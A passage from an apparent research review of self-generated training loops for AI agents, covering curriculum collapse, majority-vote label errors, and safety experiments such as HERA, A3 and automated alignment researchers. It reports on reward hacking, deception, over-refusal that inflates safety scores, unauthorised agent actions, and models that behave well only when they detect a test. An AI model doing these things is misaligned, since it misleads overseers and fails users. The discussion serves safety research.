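| Learned curriculum, λ = 0.3, with half the problems from the original dataset | 58.3 |

The learned curriculum did worst of the original four, and its results got worse the longer it ran. The model scored 48.9% after 25 training steps and 40.5% after 100. By then, the network was choosing a single hard setting every time.

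The formula for the best shares helps explain both the collapse and the repair. With λ = 0.01, a lead of 0.05 in learnability makes one setting about 148 times (e⁵) as likely as another. With λ = 0.3, even the largest possible lead, 0.25, makes it 2.3 times as likely. The larger bonus moved the curriculum most of the way back to random choice, and the score returned to roughly the level of random settings.

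Adding original problems raised the score by another seven points, but only to about the level reached by training on those problems alone. The student didn't try mixing the original problems with random ones, so the learned curriculum may have contributed nothing. With only 50 test problems, a difference of a few points could also be due to chance.

EvoEnv provides stronger evidence that variety matters. Its model is rewarded partly for writing environments whose wording and code differ from those of earlier ones, and this part of the reward counts for more when recent environments have been repetitive. After 100 training steps, EvoEnv had accepted 840 new environments. It raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average on seven tests by 2.4 points. Without the reward for variety, the gain was 0.6 points, and without the reward for valid environments of suitable difficulty, it was 0.5. More than half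 of the full gain came from a science test and a coding test that Shi and colleagues ran only once, so the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain.

Even with this reward, the curriculum became lopsided. The ten original environments covered sorting, graphs, games and several other subjects, but 68% of the new ones involved number theory. Shi and colleagues cite their count of 45 distinct environment types as evidence of breadth, but a loop can keep adding new types while most of the training goes to one subject.

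### Answers that change with the agent

Self-generated training can also go wrong when the answers are incorrect. R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains two models together, a challenger that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers them. There is no answer key, so the system treats the solver's most common answer as correct. If the solver gives the same wrong answer in seven of 12 attempts, the training rewards that mistake and makes it more likely in the next round.

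Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, ran a loop of this kind for seven rounds, starting from Qwen3-8B-Base. They kept R-Zero's reward for the challenger, which favours questions where about half the solver's attempts agree. They also added a stricter filter, which discards a question unless the most common answer has at least 1.6 times as many votes as the next. The solver's average on five mathematics tests rose from 63.4% before training to 69.5% in round 3. It then fell to 69.0% in round 5, 68.6% in round 6 and 68.0% in round 7.

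The decline was slow and the solver kept most of its gain, but the answers it learned from were getting worse. With a looser filter, the most common answer was correct for 83% of 200 sampled questions in round 1 and 65% in round 5. Harder questions may explain some of the drop. Wei and colleagues also cite work by Shafayat and colleagues in which training on majority answers led to gains and then, in longer runs, to collapse.

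Wei and colleagues found that R-Zero raised Qwen3-8B-Base's average over nine benchmarks from 50.0% to 53.8%, but in Shi and colleagues' tests it lowered the average of all three models, as the table shows.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Nemotron-Cascade-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 72.4 | 71.0 |
| R-Zero | 47.8 | 71.8 | 69.0 |
| Fixed mathematics problems | 45.8 | 64.8 | 63.8 |
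| Fixed hand-written environments | 50.3 | 69.2 | 69.5 |
| EvoEnv | 53.1 | 74.8 | 73.2 |

The most likely explanation is that the models had different amounts of training beforehand. Wei and colleagues used base models, which have had little or no training in following instructions. Such models can improve a lot by learning to use what they already know. Training on mathematics alone with Wei and colleagues' method raised OctoThinker-8B's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic subjects, from 14.9% to 44.3%. New knowledge can hardly explain such a large gain. The models in the table had already had extensive further training, so they had less to gain from learning to use what they knew.

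Shi and colleagues argue that improvement lasts only if the environments have *stable solve–verify asymmetry*, meaning the model can write a program to answer or check a puzzle more reliably than it can solve the puzzle by reasoning in words. For example, a model may write a correct sorting program but make mistakes when it sorts a long list itself. A program can also build a puzzle from its answer by picking a few numbers, using their sum as the target and mixing them with other numbers. Finding numbers that add up to the target is hard, but checking a proposed set takes only addition. In both cases, the program stays the same as the model changes, so a mistake the model often makes doesn't come to be treated as correct.

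The results over 100 training steps fit this argument. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average training score fell from 0.88 to 0.61 as EvoEnv's environments became harder, while its accuracy on 50 unseen environments from another project rose from 72.4% to 80.4%. With a fixed set of training environments, that accuracy stayed near 72%. A model can therefore improve while its training score falls, so developers also need a held-out test whose difficulty doesn't change.

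However, EvoEnv also differs from R-Zero in its reviews, its reward for variety, its reuse of environments and other ways, so the comparison can't show that the source of the answers made the difference. 100 steps is also a short run for a claim about lasting improvement. A fixed program can also be wrong. If it misapplies the airline's baggage rule, it will reward the same mistake until the system retires the program. Shi and colleagues limit their claims to puzzles that a compact program can generate and check, and they say interactive tool use would need other ways to establish what is correct.

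### Overfitting to known failures

An agent can get better at the failures its training loop has collected without getting better in general. Researchers in language understanding met this problem earlier, when they asked people to write training examples that would fool a model. Kaushik and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions either to fool a model or with no model involved. Models trained on the first kind usually did better on other questions written to fool a model, but worse on a varied set of questions from other sources.

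Wallace and colleagues (2022) had more success by continuing for 20 rounds and updating the model that people were trying to fool. The task was to judge whether a passage supports a statement. Models trained on the resulting examples made 26% fewer errors on a test compiled by experts than models trained on ordinary examples. Wallace and colleagues argue that many rounds together cover much more of the task than a few rounds, which capture only some kinds of mistake. The number of rounds may not explain the whole difference, because the two experiments also used different tasks and tests, and the later one drew on only a small set of passages.

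A skill from SkillMentor shows how closely a correction can fit one failure. The task was to turn off non-essential recurring alarms before a holiday. The skill tells the agent to turn off every recurring alarm except those for watering the plants, cleaning the house and a weekly work meeting. Bao and colleagues say this makes the skill robust to changes in the list of alarms. But the agent would also turn off another user's daily reminder to take medicine.

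SkillMentor wouldn't catch this, because it accepts a skill if the agent's score rises by more than 0.5 on the same task that exposed the failure. It later deletes the skill only if the agent succeeds in fewer than 5% of the tasks for which it retrieves the skill. Testing the skill on a second task with different alarms would be a better check. The skills are still useful as a group, since they raised the Qwen3.5-4B agent's AppWorld score from 24.4% to 35.1%, but we can't tell from that average which of them apply beyond their original tasks.

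### Testing the safeguards

SkillMentor's main protection against narrowing is a *diversity buffer*, a store of the mentor's recent explorations. The system penalises actions that lead back to parts of the environment the store already covers well. Bao and colleagues report no run without the buffer, so its effect is unknown. In their other tests, training the mentor without the reward for finding failures lowered the agent's AppWorld score from 35.1% to 29.2%, and removing the reward for writing useful skills lowered it to 30.3%.

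They also tested whether the threshold for writing new skills should change as the agent improves. The mentor writes a skill for a failure only if the failure's gap is large enough, and by default this threshold falls gradually from 0.5 to 0.2. A constant threshold gave almost the same score, 34.8%, while one that rose to 0.8 gave 33.4%. The scores for the default and constant thresholds differed by less than the usual variation between runs, so lowering the threshold had no clear benefit.

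Wei and colleagues tested their safeguards more thoroughly. Their system, DiagEvo, adds a memory of error causes to the challenger-solver loop. A separate language model compares a failed attempt with one that gave the majority answer, finds where the reasoning first diverged and records the cause in general terms, such as not checking whether a solution still fits the problem's original conditions.

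An error cause is *active* while the challenger writes questions aimed at it. It becomes *mastered* when the solver's most common answer to each of those questions gets, on average, at least 70% of the votes. A new failure with the same cause makes it active again. Where possible, the challenger also combines an active cause with a related mastered one in a single question, which is a form of replay.

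The remaining questions come from *free exploration*, in which the challenger writes without a target. After the first round, their share is

1 / (1 + 2F/F₁)

where F is the number of recorded failures under active causes and F₁ is that number after round 1. The share is one-third in round 2. It rises to a half if the failures fall to half their original number, and to 100% if none remain.

The next table compares versions of the system on Qwen3-8B-Base. It gives average scores on five mathematics tests and four tests of general reasoning.

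| Version | Mathematics (%) | General reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 72.3 | 38.8 |
| Free exploration only | 69.5 | 37.2 |
| Targeted questions only | 70.1 | 37.6 |
| Constant mixture, 30% free exploration | 71.2 | 37.6 |
| Causes never become mastered | 70.1 | 37.1 |
| No combining with mastered causes | 70.8 | 37.5 |

Targeted questions alone did only slightly better than free exploration alone. The benefit came from using both, which supports the concern that a curriculum limited to known weaknesses becomes too narrow. Keeping mastered skills in the questions also helped, although the test scores don't show whether it helped by preventing forgetting or by making the questions more varied.

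Free exploration accounts for 6.1 points of the complete system's 8.9-point gain in mathematics. Diagnosis and memory add the other 2.8 points, or 31% of the gain, compared with the 14% that feedback contributed in CoEvolve. The versions with and without diagnosis and memory both ran for seven rounds with the same filter, so the comparison between them is fairly close. But the complete system also had an additional language model to describe mistakes. A list of another solver's mistakes might have helped as much, and none of the ablations tests this.

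The changing mixture needs careful tuning. The 2 in the formula comes from a setting that Wei and colleagues chose using 600 questions with known answers. When they replaced it with 5 or 0.5, the mathematics score fell to 71.4% and 71.3%, about the same as with the best constant mixture.

The label "mastered" is also unreliable, because it is based on whether answers agree, not whether they are correct. One question asks for the sum of all real solutions to √(x + 6) = x. Squaring both sides gives 3 and −2, but only 3 satisfies the original equation. In an early round, the solver added the two and answered 1. If it made this kind of mistake on every attempt, its answers would all agree and the system would record the cause as mastered. The system would not reopen it later, because it counts an attempt as a failure only when the answer differs from the majority. Wei and colleagues acknowledge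 that a shared error can get past their filter.

SPADE, a 2026 system, uses a different method to judge where an agent needs practice. It stores each past environment with an estimate of regret, which is the agent's score with a hint minus its score without one. Like true regret, this estimate is zero for an impossible task.

DiagEvo's safeguards made the solver peak higher and later, but they didn't stop it from declining afterward. The complete system reached 72.3% in round 5, then fell to 72.0% and 71.4%, a loss of 0.9 points. Free exploration lost 1.0 points over the same two rounds. Wei and colleagues used 600 questions with known answers to decide which version of each solver to keep, and all three runs of the complete system also did best on these questions in round 5. The loop itself had no such test and would have kept training.

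## Experiments on unsafe behaviour

When an agent fails because it lacks an ability, success on varied new tasks is fairly good evidence that it has gained that ability. It is harder to judge whether training has fixed unsafe behaviour, because the agent can often behave safely already but doesn't always do so. Suppose the airline agent cancels tickets without authority and is then trained on a thousand generated cancellation requests. It could pass the generated tests because it has learned to check its authority before every important action, or because it has only learned to refuse requests that resemble the generated ones. In the second case, it might still issue an unauthorised refund.

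*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026), a position paper, argues that training can teach only a surface cue for safety if the agent's input doesn't show what the user intends and what the agent is authorized to do. It also claims that safety training can make a model less safe. The first claim doesn't apply if the developer puts the missing information where the agent can find it.

### Pairs of solvable and unsolvable tasks

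*HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents that keep going when they should decline. Its system generates pairs of tasks with the same request and tools. The agent can complete one version, but should decline the other because a change to the environment has removed some evidence, made official records conflict or withdrawn a permission.

In one pair, the agent has to decide whether to postpone outdoor work in Los Angeles. The team must postpone if the forecast reaches 95°F, the chance of rain exceeds 40% or winds may exceed 20 mph. In the solvable version, the forecast is 93°F with no chance of rain and light winds, so the work goes ahead. In the unsolvable version, the chance of rain is missing and no tool can supply it, so the agent should report what it found without making a decision.

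The agent can't use the wording of the request to tell the versions apart, but in this example the forecast tool labels the missing value as unavailable and unrecoverable. An agent could learn to stop whenever it sees such a label, which wouldn't help when a real database returns an out-of-date record without warning.

A deliberately unsolvable task is easy to confuse with a broken one, so HERA checks both the solvable and unsolvable versions. A separate model must complete the solvable version using only the public tools. For the unsolvable version, the system looks for other permitted ways to satisfy the request, and a failed attempt alone doesn't count as proof that there are none. Undoing the change that made the task unsolvable must make it solvable again.

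The loop starts with 20 pairs and runs for six rounds. In each round, a language model groups the agent's failures by cause, and the system designs five new pairs around them. The system adds the batch to the training pool only if the agent fails to decline at least two of the five unsolvable tasks and a review of the trajectories confirms that faulty tasks or scoring didn't cause these failures. It adds all five pairs, including any the agent already handles well.

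HERA revises the agent's *harness*, the software around the model, which includes its prompts, memory, tools and control logic. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the same model in a different harness would behave as it did before.

A coding agent writes four successive revisions per round. HERA compares them with the current harness on 15 validation pairs not used for diagnosis. It adopts a revision only if that revision raises the share of unsolvable tasks that are declined or the share of pairs that are handled correctly, and lowers neither. Each pair accounts for 6.7 percentage points and each version gets a single attempt, so luck could easily decide which revision is adopted.

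### HERA's held-out results

The final test has 60 pairs from subject areas that the training didn't use. The same pipeline generated them, and the researchers then reviewed and revised them by hand. The table gives the number of successes out of 60 for the model used in development, GPT-5.6-Luna, calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Unsolvable tasks declined | Solvable tasks completed | Both versions correct |
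|---|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 37 | 41 | 29 |
| Original harness with an instruction about declining | 41 | 38 | 28 |
| Harness revised on the first 20 pairs | 46 | 43 | 36 |
| Revised with untargeted new pairs as well | 48 | 45 | 39 |
| Revised with pairs based on the original harness's failures | 47 | 45 | 44 |
| Full HERA | 50 | 46 | 42 |

The last column is the best measure of judgement, because an agent that declined everything would score 60 in the first column but zero in the last. The simple instruction made the agent decline more often but complete fewer tasks.

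HERA got 13 more pairs right than the original harness. Seven of these came from revising the harness on the first 20 pairs, three from adding untargeted pairs, and three (23% of the gain) from targeting the current failures, though a difference of three pairs could be chance. The version that targeted only the original harness's failures got two more pairs right than full HERA, so updating the diagnosis each round had no clear benefit on this measure.

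The results on HERA's own tasks are much more favourable. HERA handled 78% of the 50 pairs in its training pool correctly, compared with 58% for the version revised with untargeted pairs. On the held-out pairs, its lead shrank from 20 points to five.

With the finished harness, 19 other models also declined more of the unsolvable tasks, by an average of 15.3 points. Six of them completed slightly fewer of the solvable tasks. This is good evidence that the new rules don't depend on one model, but it comes from the same 60 pairs. Luo and colleagues also combine missing forecasts and missing permissions in one score, so the results don't show how well the harness prevents the more dangerous mistakes.

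### Generalising from one unsafe answer

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), from a research programme run by the AI company Anthropic, describes a system that changes a model's weights. The system starts with one example of unsafe behaviour. An agent proposes other kinds of query that might cause the same failure, tests them on the model and uses the results to propose more. Ten iterations produce 50–60 kinds of query, each with 20 harmful examples and 20 harmless counterparts.

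The system uses about 70% of these kinds for training and sets aside 10% to test transfer. It then trains the model to imitate safe answers, mixed with ordinary training data to limit forgetting. The aim is a failure rate below 5% without the model refusing many harmless queries.

One experiment targeted *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. On the kinds of query that A3 had set aside, the trained model failed 5.3% of the time and was too defensive on 1.1% of harmless queries. On a sycophancy benchmark from other researchers, training lowered the failure rate from 68% to 42%. The two tests measure somewhat different behaviour, so their failure rates aren't directly comparable. Still, a developer who looked only at the generated queries would conclude that the problem was nearly gone, even though much of it remained on the outside benchmark.

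The set-aside queries may also have been fairly easy. For a different failure, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on the 10% of separately generated prompts that produced the worst answers. That model failed on 19% of A3's validation queries, which were of the same kinds as A3's training data, but on only 12.7% of queries from the set-aside kinds. It had trained on neither set, so the set-aside queries were easier for this model, although they were meant to be a harder test.

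The paper attributes A3's better results to choosing queries adaptively and adjusting the training mixture. The comparison changes both at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from finding the model's weaknesses.

The repair was also less effective on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. The system used ordinary data for 85% of the training to prevent forgetting, and the sycophancy failure rate fell by only just over two points.

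### Automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents more freedom by letting them devise the training method as well as the data. The agents received benchmark scores as feedback rather than a diagnosis of individual failures. The version on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

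The study covers ten failures:

- sycophancy
- complying with *jailbreaks*, which are harmful requests disguised to avoid a refusal
- *prompt injection*, or obeying instructions hidden in data
- power seeking
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- privacy violations
- *reward hacking*, or exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty

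For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate evaluator. The rules banned benchmark data and answers copied from stronger models, and a monitoring model checked the code before each run.

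The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

share closed = (trained score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 43%, and one that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

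The evaluator rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematical ability, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. This check could miss drops of about 11 points. The reported methods lowered the instruction-following score for all ten failures, and for five of them the drop was 9.5–12 points.

### Testing what the agents had not optimised

Each of the ten failures had one further benchmark that the agents never saw, and the leading method beat the untrained model on all ten of these. Some of them, such as a prompt-injection test in which the model uses tools, are quite different from the benchmarks the agents optimised for. Others are more similar, such as the power-seeking test, which uses new games from a benchmark the agents had already optimised for.

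Chen and colleagues also tested the selected methods with Petri, a tool in which another model invents new scenarios and converses with the trained model. Models trained with these methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length. Petri is a cleaner test than the hidden benchmarks, because the researchers had used those benchmarks to select the methods.

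On Petri's deception scale, where 10 is worst, the untrained model scored 7.5. A method in the middle of the benchmark ranking lowered this to 5.4, while one near the top lowered it to 5.7. The extra benchmark gains therefore did not measurably reduce deception in the new scenarios. Those gains may have been specific to the benchmarks. However, the researchers audited only four methods for deception and do not settle on an explanation.

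Using several benchmarks mattered because gains on one could fail to carry over to others. When one team optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there but only 2.0% on a second prompt-injection benchmark. On a third, the figure was −11.9%, meaning the model got worse.

Methods for resisting jailbreaks also failed to transfer between benchmarks, even though all the benchmarks tested whether a model refuses harmful requests. Three teams each optimised for a different benchmark, and the median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% or 79.2% of the gap, depending on the team. On benchmarks that a team hadn't used, its winning method changed the average score by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

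A model can also raise its safety score simply by refusing more often. On one jailbreak benchmark, methods that refused too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed a check for over-refusal. A loop that generates only harmful requests would favour the methods that over-refuse.

Fixing one failure can make another worse. In a week-long experiment, agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. Of 340 trained versions, 116 improved on all ten, but 135 became more willing to help with harmful activities. Most of these increases were small. A loop that tested only for the failure being fixed wouldn't have detected them.

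### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven failures.

They caution against treating this as a direct comparison. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the best automated method was the highest scorer of about 150, so luck inflates its score. The scoring rule also made the lack of revision more damaging, because one unimproved benchmark reduces the whole score to zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero, though one round of feedback might have been enough to correct some of those ideas.

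### Faults that appear only in some contexts

A model might also behave well only when it recognises a test. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model more likely to mention that it was being tested. This check can't detect a model that responds to signs of a test without mentioning them.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) finds that common remedies for harmful training data can leave bad behaviour that appears only in particular contexts. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on bad security advice that the prompts presented as teaching material. Training on answers from the model itself removed the hidden misbehaviour. When the prompts didn't present the advice as teaching material, the same remedy left the model misbehaving broadly. A remedy that works on one set of data may therefore fail on another, and tests in ordinary contexts may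 not reveal the bad behaviour that remains.

Later training could also bring a fault back. Anthropic acknowledges that the study of automated researchers didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Human review of generated tasks

A verifier's errors do more damage when the target is unsafe behaviour. Rejecting a correct fare calculation usually just wastes some of the agent's practice, but rewarding an unauthorised cancellation makes the agent more likely to repeat it. Yang and colleagues say that safety-critical uses of CoEvolve may need human oversight, limits set by policy and continuous auditing before new tasks enter training. They suggest starting a review when a task carries a particular risk, but they don't test this.

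The other studies used human review mainly for their tests. Luo and colleagues reviewed the 60 held-out pairs by hand but used automatic checks to select the training pairs. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses to check that the answers were correct and that the model was showing the intended fault rather than misunderstanding the task.

A sample of this size can miss many errors. If 5% of the examples are faulty, the chance that 25 random ones contain no fault is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%. Checking every task would catch more, but it is expensive. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, a ten-minute review would cost $25 per task. That is at least six times the $2–4 that Noronha and colleagues' system spends to generate a task. Reviewing both versions of HERA's 50 training pairs would cost a manageable $2,500,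 but reviewing the 5,000 tasks in Agent-World's first stage of reinforcement learning would cost $125,000.

A developer could reduce the cost of human review by having people check only the tasks that involve payments, deletions, permissions or private data, plus a random sample of the rest. The reviewers should look at successes as well as failures, because a faulty verifier can pass unsafe conduct. They could also review the program that generates the tasks, since one correction can fix thousands of tasks.

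People will still miss some faults. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn of systematic errors that neither humans nor AI agents notice, particularly in work with no clear standard for a correct result. A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers make the same mistake. For the airline agent, reviewers can check a proposed cancellation against a written rule. They have less guidance when a generated task requires a judgement about whether an agent was deceptive, and that judgement determines what the training rewards.
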